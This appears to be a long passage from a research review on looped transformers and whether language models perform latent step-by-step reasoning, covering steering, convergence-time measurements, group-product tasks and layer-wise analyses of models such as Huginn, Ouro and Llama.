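Wu and colleagues then exchanged attention patterns between the one-hop and two-hop versions of the same run. With second-layer patterns from the two-hop run, the one-hop run gave the two-hop answer 65.9% of the time, up from 0.1%. The reverse exchange raised the two-hop run's rate of one-hop answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. So J works largely by changing where the heads attend, though the remaining cases show that it also changes something else that affects the answer.

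### The same tests in a language model

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, a family of looped language models trained on up to 7.7 trillion tokens. According to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), Ouro runs its whole stack of 48 layers four times, and training scores the output of every pass.

Wu and colleagues rewrote the ring as a story for Ouro-2.6B. Ten sentences, in shuffled order, state who passes a letter to whom, and the model has to name the person who holds it after a given number of transfers. They fine-tuned the model on one to four transfers and froze it. They then trained a version of J, applied before passes 2, 3 and 4, on one to eight transfers.

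On 256 questions with eight transfers, the model got none right alone and 251 right with J. Four passes were enough for eight transfers, so if the model follows them one after another, it must average at least two per pass. But J was trained on questions of this length, so the result does not show that the model can go beyond its training.

The pattern test again distinguished the positions the heads attend to from the information they read there. In each pair, both prompts contained the same seven-transfer route to person C but differed in whom C passes the letter to. Copying the patterns of 16 heads in the fourth pass gave the equivalent of E in 71.1% of cases, and copying their outputs gave D in 93.8%. Copying patterns from neighbouring heads in the same layers never gave E.

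When Wu and colleagues copied the patterns of those 16 heads from a steered run into an unsteered one with the same prompt, the number of correct answers rose from 0 to 248. The opposite swap reduced the steered run's correct answers to 0. These results concern only the last transfer, because in the fourth pass the steered pattern already points to the sentence that contains the answer. Copying it supplies the result of the first seven transfers and leaves one lookup. The experiment identifies the heads that perform that lookup but doesn't show how the model got to C.

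### Training the model to take single steps

If J only selects among operations that the block has learned, changing the training should change what J can do. Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of eight-pass models on eight-hop walks. The two models in each pair had the same starting weights and data. One trained only on the final answer, while the other also had to give the node for hop t after pass t.

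On an extra pass, all five models trained on single steps advanced one node, while all five trained on the final answer stayed at the same node. With J, the single-step models took one hop with 100% accuracy and two hops with 13.2%, while the final-answer models reached 66.5% and 50.5%. Training can therefore make a block perform one step per pass, but the block then becomes harder to steer towards anything else.

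A second experiment on Ouro shows a drawback this can have. The model received a list of 24 words and had to repeatedly delete the leftmost pair of adjacent opposites. In "hot near far cold", it would first delete "near far" and then "hot cold". One version was trained to report one deletion per pass, reaching the fourth on the fourth pass. The other was trained to report only the requested deletion, which could be any of the first four, after the last pass. By the third pass, this second version already answered 255 of 256 questions correctly.

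Wu and colleagues then trained a J for each version on up to eight deletions, still with four passes. On the fifth to eighth deletions, the final-answer version reached 98.0% and the single-step version 7.8%. Four passes at one deletion each can't reach the fifth, so the single-step version would have needed a different procedure from the one it had learned. The comparison used only one model of each kind, and a different intervention might have done better.

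### How the two studies fit together

Both studies found models that move through the intermediate nodes in order without receiving them as targets. With eight passes and eight hops, all three seeds in Sesodia and colleagues' experiment stayed near one hop per pass, compared with five of 12 in Wu and colleagues' experiment. It is unclear why the results differ, because the studies used different block sizes, ranges of hops in training and methods of reading the nodes.

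The two studies' causal tests cover different parts of the walk. Sesodia and colleagues' successful test concerns only the final answer. Copying an attention pattern shows that the model looks up an arrow in the current prompt, but only for a single pass. Neither study alters a node and tracks the effect through a whole walk on a new ring. The patches by Massoli and colleagues come closest, but they were tested on facts stored in the weights.

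A looped model can also cover a different number of hops in each pass while applying the same rule every time. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified looped model on the connectivity task that Ye and colleagues used. Each pass applies the same operation, which triples the model's reach, so the model covers 3 edges after one pass, 9 after two and 27 after three. The second pass therefore adds 6 edges and the third adds 18.

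## Why can tests fail once a repeated computation has settled?

A looped model runs for as many passes as its developers set, even if it reaches the answer in the first few. In that case, a test that skips a late pass or compares it with the next one examines the model after it has finished the computation. Zhang and colleagues show in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* that such tests can give the same result for a step-by-step loop and a one-pass shortcut, and they propose a measurement that distinguishes the two.

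### A loop that has already finished

Suppose two looped models each run for eight passes to compute the running parity of the list 1, 0, 1, 1, meaning the parity of the entries up to and including each position. A dash marks a position that has no answer yet.

| After pass | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 – – – | 1 1 0 1 |
| 2 | 1 1 – – | 1 1 0 1 |
| 3 | 1 1 0 – | 1 1 0 1 |
| 4 to 8 | 1 1 0 1 | 1 1 0 1 |

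From pass 4 onwards, both models are at a fixed point. If G is one pass and h* is the settled state, then G(h*) = h*, so further passes also return h*. Skipping pass 6 therefore changes nothing in either model. Passes 6 and 7 look identical because the same weights act on the same vectors. The models differ only in their first three passes.

Skipping an early pass doesn't help. Unless the block receives a signal that identifies the current pass, skipping pass 2 produces the same final state as stopping one pass early. Model A would still finish in time.

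Trained models only approach a fixed point, but the argument still roughly holds if each further pass barely changes the state and the block shrinks small differences. Whether a model looks settled can also depend on the measure. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) found that in a looped language model trained with two passes, the internal vectors kept converging in direction, while a measure that included their length still showed changes of 12–20% per pass.

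### Sixty-four models that the tests could not rank

Zhang and colleagues trained 64 looped transformers on two tasks: computing running parity and adding one to a binary number. The models differed in their seeds, their position encodings, their number of passes and whether they received the input again on every pass. All were perfectly accurate at the training lengths. On longer inputs, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 100%, and within one setup it ranged from 10% to 95% depending on the seed.

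The usual tests did not detect these differences. In the 50 models that solved enough examples to test, skipping one pass never made a correct answer wrong. Successive passes were mostly similar, and every similarity measure correlated at most weakly with accuracy on longer inputs (absolute rank correlations of at most 0.32). On solved inputs, the states of all 64 models changed by less than 1% per pass over the last third of the run. This fits the fixed-point argument, although Zhang and colleagues did not prove that the models meet its conditions.

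### Measuring when each answer settles

Zhang and colleagues instead decode the output at every position after every pass. For an input of length n, the convergence time τ(n, i) is the first pass after which the output at position i no longer changes. In the table above, model A's four convergence times are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and model B's are all 1. The convergence time of a whole input is that of its slowest position.

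How this time grows with length identifies the mechanism. The next table compares a shortcut that takes three passes, a scan that doubles its reach with each pass, and a serial process that solves two positions per pass.

| Mechanism | n = 32 | n = 64 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 3 passes | 3 passes | None |
| Parallel scan | 5 | 6 | One pass per doubling |
| Serial process | 16 | 32 | In proportion to n |

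The measure covers only inputs that the model solves, and it requires at least three lengths. It also shows when the output appears, and the computation behind that output may have finished earlier.

To calibrate the measure, Zhang and colleagues forced a parity model to work serially by revealing one more bit on each pass. The model's convergence time rose by exactly one pass per extra bit, so the measure can detect a known serial process. The evidence that it can detect a shortcut is weaker. The paper reports flat readings for its shortcut controls, but the parity models it trained with a fixed 12 passes gave slopes of about 0.4 passes per bit over the narrow range they solved.

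### A solved stretch that grows at constant speed

In the main experiments, models were trained to compute running products in groups such as S4, A5 and S5, giving an answer at every position. Training inputs had up to 32 moves. In every model that learned S4 or A5, the correct answers formed an unbroken stretch from the start of the input, and each pass extended that stretch by a nearly constant number of positions. The models did this even though a scan would work for both groups, and S4 also has a constant-depth method because it is solvable.

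The number of passes in training set the speed. These are the median speeds on S4:

| Passes in training for n moves | Speed required | Speed measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 positions per pass | 0.51 |
| n | 1 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 |

The speed is therefore close to the training length divided by the number of training passes. Across 23 models, it scaled as the required speed to the power 0.98 ± 0.04, where a power of 1 would mean exact proportionality.

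Part of this rule follows from the training set-up. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that in similar models each position reads only earlier ones, so a model processes the first ten moves identically whether or not more follow. If training includes ten-move inputs with ten passes, position 10 must be correct by pass 10 in longer inputs too. This sets a minimum speed but doesn't explain why the models go no faster. Zhang and colleagues did not look for faster solutions that would be equally easy to learn, and they present the rule as an empirical regularity.

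The rule also has exceptions. On A5, models that needed four positions per pass reached only about 2.5. Parity models never dropped below one position per pass, no matter how many passes they had, perhaps because combining several bits at once is no harder than combining two.

### Extra passes help, then often hurt

If a model solves its input from left to right, stopping it early should cause errors only at the late positions. An S5 model that solves one position per pass should get half of a 32-move input right after 16 passes and three quarters after 24. The measured accuracy was 51% after 16 passes, 78% after 24 and 99% after 32.

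Extra passes can also improve accuracy at late positions that a model never reached in training. One set of S4 models was trained with about eight passes for 32 moves. These models averaged 69% accuracy after eight passes and 97% after 16. They had seen this input length in training, so the improvement must come from the extra passes. It is hard to explain if the models use a shortcut that finishes in a fixed number of passes.

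After 48 passes, however, the same models fell to 78%. Some A5 models fell from 76% after 16 passes to 13% after 48. Researchers call this decline overthinking. These models had not settled on their answers, so the fixed-point argument does not apply to them at those lengths. Zhang and colleagues suggest stopping after n/v passes, where n is the number of moves and v is the number of positions the model solves per pass, measured on training lengths. A model that solves 2.4 positions per pass would stop after 20 passes on 48 moves. In their tests, this rule came close to the best possible choice.

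### Overwriting one position at one pass

To test whether the solved stretch causes the later answers, Zhang and colleagues replaced the state at one position after one pass with a state from another input, then let the model finish. In two models and all 72 combinations of position and pass, the replacement did no damage at any earlier position. The test had to come out this way because the models have no position codes. They can represent the order of the moves only if each position receives information just from the ones before it, so a change at one position can't affect earlier ones.

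Later positions that the model had already solved kept their answers, while those it had not yet solved ended up with wrong answers, and the boundary between them moved at the model's measured speed. When the overwritten position itself had already been solved, one A5 model nearly always restored its answer, but three other models lost it at least 95% of the time.

Damaging a state shows that later answers depend on it, but not that the model applies the right rule to it. Zhou and colleagues tested this with small finite-state machines. Each prompt gave a machine's transition table and 32 input symbols. The models had one pass per symbol, and the researchers read each position k after pass k. They paired inputs that differed only in their first eight symbols, then copied the vector at position 8 after pass 8 from one run (the donor) into the other. In ten models, and in all 237 pairs where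 the swap should change later results, every later state and output followed the donor's state exactly.

A similar swap in the ring experiments was ambiguous because the copied vector might already have held the donor's final answer. That can't have happened here because position 8 never reads the later symbols, so the models must have computed 24 further steps from the state they received. This is some of the clearest evidence that a trained transformer runs a loop, although the swap does not show how the vector encodes the state.

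### An answer can appear before its state is ready

Convergence time would miss much of this computation. Zhou and colleagues trained these models only on the last answer, and the earlier answers faded soon after they appeared. By pass 32, almost no input had all its answers right, although each answer had been right when the model computed it. Accuracy on even the last answer fell from 100% after pass 32 to 61% after pass 33 and 22% after pass 64. For such models, the first pass with a correct answer is more informative than the pass after which the answer stops changing.

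A state can also be unfinished even when its answer lasts. When training scored one randomly chosen position per example instead of always the last, the models kept 99.8% of their final answers at pass 64. But when the researchers froze each position's vector as soon as its answer appeared, accuracy on the last position fell to 4.1%. Freezing the vectors two passes later restored it to 99.8%. Later positions evidently depend on something that a state gains only after its answer becomes readable, possibly information about order or timing.

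States can also become too old for the model to use. In one looped model in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, the correct entity could still be read from an old state 97% of the time, but the model's score for the next step dropped from 0.65 to 0.04. Adding a fixed vector, estimated from the average difference between fresh and old states, raised the score to 0.70.

### Does sharing weights produce the loop?

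Li and colleagues found that ordinary transformers trained on similar tasks learned scans. Zhang and colleagues argue that sharing weights causes the difference. As a control, they fixed the effective depth at 12 layers and varied how many separate sets of weights those layers used. The table shows accuracy on 64 moves for models with the same total number of weights.

| Sets of weights | S4 | A5 |
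|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully shared) | 21% | 10% |
| 2 | 28% | 15% |
| 3 | 27% | 5% |
| 12 (untied) | 15% | 5% |

The untied models did worst on S4, and no A5 model with three or more sets of weights learned the task. But two sets did better than one on both groups. When all models used vectors of the same width, which gave the untied models more weights in total, they also beat the fully shared ones, by 26% to 21% on S4 and 15% to 10% on A5. Sharing therefore makes better use of a limited number of weights, but these results don't show that it is necessary.

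The algorithm the untied models used also can't be inferred from these accuracies. The claim that sharing weights replaces a scan with a serial process depends on comparing the looped models with ordinary transformers from other studies. A separate control gives the claim some support. The looped models still worked from left to right when given learned position codes, which would help them address the distant positions a scan needs.

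### Hard in theory and hard to learn

A5 and S5 are equally hard in complexity theory, but under the standard training schedule the looped models could learn A5 and never learned S5. The theory gives no reason to expect trouble with either group, because it limits only models of fixed depth, and the looped models ran more passes on longer inputs.

Models had trouble with S5 even on products of two elements. The S5 multiplication table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries, four times as many as the table for A5. Small models learned the A5 table in about 4,000 training steps but had not learned the S5 table after 40,000. Models with vectors twice as wide learned the S5 table in 6,500 steps. When Zhang and colleagues trained these wider models on pairs for longer before moving to chains, all ten runs learned S5 and got at least 92% of inputs completely right on chains twice as long as those used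 in training.

Models that learned the table did not always learn to chain the products. Only eight of 22 A5 runs from scratch did, and the others never got past the second position. Starting from a successful model was more reliable. In all four attempts to retrain A5 models with fewer passes, the models kept the procedure and roughly doubled their speed.

Forcing the models to work serially by revealing one move per pass, as in the calibration, was less successful. It worked for parity but failed on A5 and S5, even when the answers were also scored after every pass during training.

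Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, had more success with a different constraint. They gave the model the whole input and trained pass k to give the state after k moves. They also rescaled the internal vectors after each pass so their lengths could not drift. They trained a pretrained language model with 0.5 billion weights on S5 with up to 16 moves. All three seeds were at least 99% accurate at 256 moves, 16 times the maximum training length. Without the rescaling, accuracy fell to chance well before 256 moves, and accuracy was also much lower with training only on final answers. Larger models were less consistent. With 3 billion weights, the best seed was perfect at 256 moves, but the average across seeds was 58%.

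### Which measurements predicted success on longer inputs

Zhang and colleagues trained 16 seeds in each of three settings and took all their measurements at the training lengths. They then correlated these measurements with accuracy on longer inputs.

| Measurement | S4 | A5 | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of a 32-step input the model solves within its training passes | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
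| Similarity of successive states | −0.02 | −0.77 | 0.01 |
| Similarity of how successive passes respond to small changes | −0.61 | −0.79 | 0.11 |

The first measurement was the best predictor for A5 and parity. On S4, only the speed of the solved stretch was slightly better, at 0.87. But a model that cannot finish a 32-step input has not fully learned its training task, so much of the 0.90 for A5 may reflect the difference between seeds that learned to chain products and seeds that did not.

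The table also weakens the claim that tests of settled states are uninformative, because models whose passes began to respond alike early tended to do worse on longer inputs, on both S4 and A5. The paper gives its test lengths as 64 and 128 in the main text but as 32 and 64 in an appendix. The second pair would include a length used in training.

### From 32 bits to 512

On a public running-parity benchmark, Zhang and colleagues trained models from four random seeds on 32-bit inputs, with one pass per bit. Two of the models got at least 96% of inputs completely right at 128 bits, but none at 256 bits or at the benchmark's official length of 512. The other two failed at 64 bits. Convolutional networks, which combine only neighbouring positions at each step, had previously solved the 512-bit test. Zhang and colleagues suspect that attention over the whole input lets distant positions interfere.

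The results in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) fit this explanation. Labovich trained one-layer looped transformers on the same 32-bit data but restricted attention to a window of five positions. The best models reached the maximum score at 512 bits after 500 passes. The window rules out a scan and a one-pass count, because information can move at most four positions per pass. This shows that a looped transformer can repeat a local operation hundreds of times, but not that it would do so if it could attend to the whole input.

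*Beyond the Training Horizon* found more direct signs of interference. While one model ran on a 30-token input, the researchers replaced its state at the answer position with the state from the same pass on just the first 20 tokens. Accuracy on the next step rose from 5.5% to 83.6%. The model had the same relation to apply in both cases, so the longer input had evidently damaged the state.

Zhang and colleagues trained only small models, with at most 25 million weights, and required an answer at every position. Looped models that answer only at the end can organise the work differently. One design in *Beyond the Training Horizon* passed its state from position to position, while another kept it at the answer position and moved its attention along the input. Both could answer some longer problems correctly without showing all the intermediate states, especially when the task let them discard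 part of the history.

### Should a loop settle at all?

Labovich considers a model safe to run for any number of passes only if it reaches a correct fixed point. The fixed point must attract nearby states, vary with the input and be reachable by training. Labovich proves that a model given its input only once almost always has a countable set of fixed points, so it can only settle into one of a predetermined list of end states. Such models scored zero on 512 bits. Adding the input again on every pass removes this restriction, and rescaling the state after each pass makes stable solutions easier to find.

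A repeated computation can settle on a wrong answer. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang and colleagues trained their simplified connectivity model for three passes on paths of four nodes. It solved paths of 16 nodes perfectly after six passes but failed with fewer or more. With fewer passes, information had not travelled far enough, while extra passes let a slight bias from training build up until separate paths appeared connected. In their analysis, a model with this bias eventually settles on the answer that all nodes are connected to each other, whatever the graph.

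A loop can also succeed without a fixed point if it stops at the right time. In *Adaptive Recurrence as Algorithmic Time for Length Generalization in Addition*, Ibrahimli, Wermter and Lee (2026) trained one-layer looped models to add numbers written with the lowest digit first. The models received the input only once and learned when to stop for each digit. After training on numbers of up to 40 digits, they stayed above 99% accuracy up to 72 digits. Later digits became readable on later passes, the internal vectors changed most around the same time, and the probability of stopping rose just afterwards. A model without the stopping rule learned to add numbers of the training lengths but did poorly on longer ones, though this comparison used a single run. The researchers describe their evidence as observational because they did not intervene on the internal vectors.

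Wang and colleagues found that training a block to advance the state can conflict with training it to leave a finished state unchanged. Their models lost the answer within a few passes of finishing a long input, so they trained the model to signal when it was done. When they instead trained it to hold the final answer through extra passes, accuracy at 16 times the training length fell below 1%. Another version that held its answer, but was also trained with stretched position codes, averaged 77%, with large differences between seeds. One block can therefore do both to some extent, but it has to detect when the computation is finished.

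## Do large language models run loops inside?

The clearest loops so far appear in small models trained on one task with known intermediate states. Large language models train mostly on ordinary text, and their answers also tend to improve from layer to layer. That improvement doesn't by itself show that the model is working through a sequence of steps, because it could also come from refining a single guess.

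### Refining one guess or taking several steps

To compute (2 × 3) + 1 in steps, a model would first get 6 and then 7. A model that refines a guess might begin by favouring small numbers and then raise the score of 7 a little in every layer, without ever computing 6. Every state in refinement is a version of the final answer, whereas 6 is the answer to a subproblem, 2 × 3. Refinement can still be a loop in the strict sense, for example if every layer of a regression model applied the same rule to improve an estimate.

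If a model refines one guess in a fixed format, a single readout should work at every layer, giving a rough answer early and a better one later. Skipping a layer should make the guess less accurate without disrupting later layers, and longer problems need not require more layers. If the model works in steps, the intermediate results should appear in order, and longer chains should need more layers. Changing the intermediate result from 6 to 5 inside the model should also change the final answer to 6.

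A readout that works at only some layers rules out this simple kind of refinement, but it isn't evidence of steps, since the model may store the same guess in a different format at the other layers. The tuned lens corrects for changes of format by training a separate linear translation for each layer to predict the model's final output, so it cannot show whether the format stays the same. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) uses the ordinary logit lens instead, to measure how close each layer is to a directly readable answer.

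### Do later layers perform later steps?

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for step-by-step computation in Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model from Meta. They gave it ten grade-school maths problems, skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed them considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them little but still affected the prediction of the current token. Skipping second-half layers only for earlier tokens had almost no effect on later tokens.

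Logit lens results fit this division. From about the middle of the network, the lens's five most likely tokens increasingly matched those of the final output. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction and doesn't compute results that other parts of the model can reuse.

They then tested whether longer chains of reasoning shift the work to deeper layers, using a depth score:

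d = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l

Here l is the layer number and e_l is the effect that skipping that layer has on later layers at future tokens. If the effects in a three-layer model are 2, 1 and 1, the score is (1 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1) / 4 = 1.75. A loop across layers should raise the score as the number of steps grows. But the score did not rise with the number of hops in questions about chains of facts, or with the difficulty of competition maths problems. This test used 20 examples per level.

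In arithmetic problems, the researchers also erased individual tokens by replacing their vectors with an average. All the numbers in a sum mattered until about the middle of the network. If the model worked through the sum from left to right, the first numbers should have stopped mattering earlier than the last ones.

Scores averaged over many answer tokens could miss a short serial computation at one of them, so Curth and colleagues used a task with a one-token answer. In a typical story, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth. The prompt ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the correct next token is "daughter". The stories contained 2 to 10 relations, with 100 test stories for each length, and the models had up to 14 billion weights.

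In most of the smaller models, logit lens accuracy began to rise at the same layer for every story length. In several larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Patching showed that the models generally began to pass information about a relation to other tokens earlier in the network when the story was longer, which left more layers for combining it.

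Fine-tuning on the task strengthened the effect. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories in two ways. When they updated all the weights, correct answers to longer stories appeared at later layers, especially in the larger models. When they made only small adjustments to the attention weights, the answers appeared at about the same depth for every length, although longer stories still used more layers to combine information. The lightly adjusted models kept their accuracy on stories of 11 to 15 relations, while the fully trained ones lost some. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully trained models had already used all their depth on the training lengths, leaving none for longer stories.

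These results weaken the claim that language models always use their depth in the same way, but they don't show that the models run a loop. A parallel scan would also need more layers for longer stories, as would a model that refines its guess more slowly when it is less certain. Researchers would have to find the intermediate relations and change them to tell these explanations apart.

### Chains of facts

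Questions that combine facts are a natural place to look for intermediate results. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can first identify John Lennon, the bridge entity, and then Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 such queries. For each model, they removed the queries it could still answer when "Imagine" or "the performer of" was left out.

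The researchers read the internal vectors with Patchscopes, a method that copies a vector into a different prompt that asks the model to describe the entity at that position. If the model writes "John Lennon", the vector probably encoded Lennon. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, Patchscopes recovered the bridge entity (the intermediate entity, such as Lennon, that links the query to its answer) in 49% of correctly answered queries. On average, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 7.7, at the end of the phrase that identifies it, and the answer appeared at layer 16.9, at the last position.

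Two steps would produce this order, which also suggests why models fail. If the first step finishes too late, the remaining layers may not store the fact needed for the second. Biran and colleagues tested this by copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that the model could use the earlier layers again. For up to 66% of the queries that a model had answered wrongly, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. That figure reflects the best pair for each query, and with hundreds of pairs to try, some successes could be luck.

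The order does not hold on longer chains. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops. The table shows the average layer at which each entity first became readable in Llama 3 8B, for questions the model answered correctly.

| Hops | First bridge entity, at the subject | Final answer, at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
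| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

With four hops, the answer was readable before the first intermediate result. A strict chain could not do this, because it would need that result to find the answer. The study proposes that early layers recall many related facts at once, including some from the end of the chain, and that later layers select among them. Corrupting the early vectors at the last position lowered the probability of the correct answer, so the early recall does contribute.

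An early answer could also be a good guess, because the last relation in a question narrows the possibilities and some answers are common. The researchers selected questions for which the model knew every individual fact, but this does not rule out guessing. The averages also cover only the cases in which Patchscopes found the entity. The table is therefore good evidence against a strict chain as the general explanation, but a model might still use one on some questions.

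Invented facts make guessing much harder. According to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts learned through fine-tuning, but could combine an invented fact with a real one. Fine-tuning may have stored the second fact only in early layers, where the second hop, which happens later, could not use it.

Newer models do better on real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* describes tests in which models had to immediately answer questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions right, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. Accuracy fell with each hop, as expected if every step could fail. However, the scores don't show whether the models found the intermediate facts first.

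Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, used both an intermediate step and a shortcut to answer the same question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they approximated the model with a more readable replacement network and traced how the network's features (recognisable internal signals) influence one another. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to Austin. Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to Sacramento, so the model was using the intermediate result. But there was also a direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed the Texas features.

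### Arithmetic along parallel paths

The same study found no digit-by-digit loop when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum at roughly 92. Another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one, so a model's own account is poor evidence about its internal computation.

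This finding resembles the collection of rules of thumb that Nikankin and colleagues found in four other language models. The agreement is more convincing because the two studies used different methods and models. However, both studied short problems, for which a model has little need for a loop. Parallel paths are harder to extend to a long chain where each operation depends on the previous result.

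### Looking for steps in Huginn

A language model that reuses its layers seems a better candidate for running loops. Huginn, which has 3.5 billion weights, has two opening layers, a block of four layers that it can repeat any number of times, and two closing layers. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave it arithmetic problems with three one-digit numbers, told it to answer immediately, and ran the block 16 times.

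Huginn answered only 19% of these problems correctly. For the main test, Lu and colleagues selected 67 correct answers in which the intermediate and final results were different single digits, as in 2 × 3 + 1. They then ranked every token in the vocabulary by its score after each pass. If the model computed step by step, the 6 should approach the top of the ranking before the 7. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few passes, and the final answer generally ranked higher. The order briefly reversed around the sixth pass in most examples, and they don't explain why.

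Huginn didn't show simple refinement either, because no single readout worked throughout the block. Lu and colleagues read each vector with both the logit lens and a "coda lens", which first runs the vector through the two closing layers. After the block's first layer, the logit lens produced digits, while the coda lens mostly produced words such as "answer" and "clarification". After the fourth layer, the coda lens produced digits, while the logit lens produced unrelated words such as "unity" and "friendships".

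More passes helped Huginn little on harder problems. Without written reasoning, its accuracy on grade-school maths problems rose from 3.1% with 4 passes to 4.9% with 32, and was 4.6% with 256. With written reasoning, accuracy was 24.9% under strict scoring and 38.1% under more flexible scoring, so the extra passes are a poor substitute for writing out the steps.

### The same cycle in every pass

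In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why Huginn's layers differ. They studied Huginn, Ouro, a looped model called Parcae, and a Llama model that other researchers had converted to repeat its middle layers. In every model except Ouro, the repeated block approached what they call a cyclic fixed point.

Suppose the block has four layers, and their outputs settle at the vectors a, b, c and d. On the next pass, the first layer turns d back into a, the second turns a into b, and so on. The vectors still change from layer to layer, but every pass produces the same four. A lens that can decode a but not d will therefore give readable output after the first layer and nonsense after the fourth, on every pass. To see whether the vectors are still changing between passes, researchers have to compare the same layer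 across passes.

Attention patterns settle too. Blayney and colleagues prove that once a layer's input barely changes between passes, its attention weights barely change either. This limits the kind of loop the model can be running, because following a chain of arrows requires a head to attend to a new place for each hop. Once every head's attention has stopped changing, further passes cannot take further hops, so any hops must happen before the block settles. However, the researchers compared attention patterns averaged over heads, which might hide a few heads whose attention kept changing.

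In Ouro and Parcae, each pass also resembled a run through an entire ordinary model. Blayney and colleagues measured how widely each layer spreads its attention, on a scale from 0 (each position reads a single token) to 1 (it reads all available tokens equally). In ordinary language models, this value changes in a characteristic sequence from the early to the late layers. Ouro went through nearly the same sequence as Llama models in every pass, although it was trained with repetition from the start. Parcae's sequence matched that of an otherwise similar model trained with one pass. Huginn repeated a different sequence, which the researchers attribute to the way it rescales its vectors after every layer.

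On multiple-choice science questions, the logit lens became less accurate at the start of each later pass in Ouro and recovered by the end of the pass. The early layers apparently move the vectors out of the format for answers, and the late layers move them back. In Huginn, linear probes for the answer became more accurate over about the first ten passes, then stopped improving. Both results look more like repeated revision of an answer than a series of separate steps, but science questions have no agreed list of steps to probe for.

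Settling also determines what happens when a model runs for more passes than in training. Blayney and colleagues trained small Parcae models that differed in how much of the previous state they carry into the next pass. Models that carried over a quarter of it kept their text predictions stable well beyond the training maximum of 16 passes. Models that carried over all of it got worse, and their sequence of attention patterns drifted. Stable predictions show that the extra passes did no harm, but not that they did further work.

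### Repetition without shared weights

Training can also produce repetition in models whose layers are free to differ. Depth growing starts with a shallow model and repeatedly adds layers during training by copying those in the middle. The new layers then train separately. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) compares such models with looped and ordinary ones. The table shows results for models of equal width and an effective depth of 24 layers. The reasoning tasks include copying words and tracing assignments such as a = 3, b = 8, c = a, d = b, c = ?

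| Model | Distinct layers | Simple reasoning tasks | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 34.6 | 18.6 |
| Grown | 24 | 48.0 | 19.1 |
| 4 layers run 6 times | 4 | 33.8 | 15.1 |
| 4 layers run 4 times, with 4 separate layers before and after | 12 | 39.9 | 17.0 |

The grown and looped models depended more on their late layers than the ordinary model did. In both, the strength of the attention layers' contributions rose and fell in a cycle of four layers, the size of the copied or repeated block. Every fourth layer also drew on the output of most layers before it.

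The grown model could also run as a loop. When Kapl and colleagues repeated four of its middle layers at test time, its accuracy on a word-copying task rose to as much as twice the original level, although it had never trained with repeated layers. One extra repetition brought most of the gain, and more than two often reduced accuracy. Repeating layers rarely helped the ordinary model.

These are signs of similar computation at regular intervals, but the measurements cover the size and influence of the layers' contributions, not intermediate results. The layer-swapping results are also inconclusive. Swapping layers badly damaged the model made entirely of one repeated block, while the grown model and the model with separate first and last layers tolerated it. A swap should disrupt a sequence of different operations, but it would change nothing if two neighbouring layers each performed the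 same step.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found matching patterns for one ability, learning from examples in the prompt. Grown models repeated the relevant behaviour across their depth, and looped models repeated it across passes. Both relied more than ordinary models on induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of a pattern.

In another design, the model learns during training how much to repeat each layer. Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, let each layer of a 12-layer model repeat up to three, five or seven times, with no penalty for stopping late. After training on ordinary text, late layers repeated more than early ones. With up to three repetitions, the error in predicting mathematical text was 22% lower than in a comparable model without repetition, and 6% lower than in a model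 with 36 separate layers. The 36-layer model did better on common-sense questions. Training to predict text therefore somewhat favors repeating layers, especially for mathematics, though the extra repetitions could be refining a guess.

### When the training questions require a chain

Unlike ordinary models, the looped models that Kohli and colleagues trained could combine facts that had appeared only separately in training. Early in training, a model answered training questions correctly, but the logit lens revealed no bridge entity, as if the model had memorised the answers. Later, the lens revealed the bridge entity, and the model could combine facts in new ways if it had already seen them in other combinations. It needed much more training before it could combine facts it had seen only separately.

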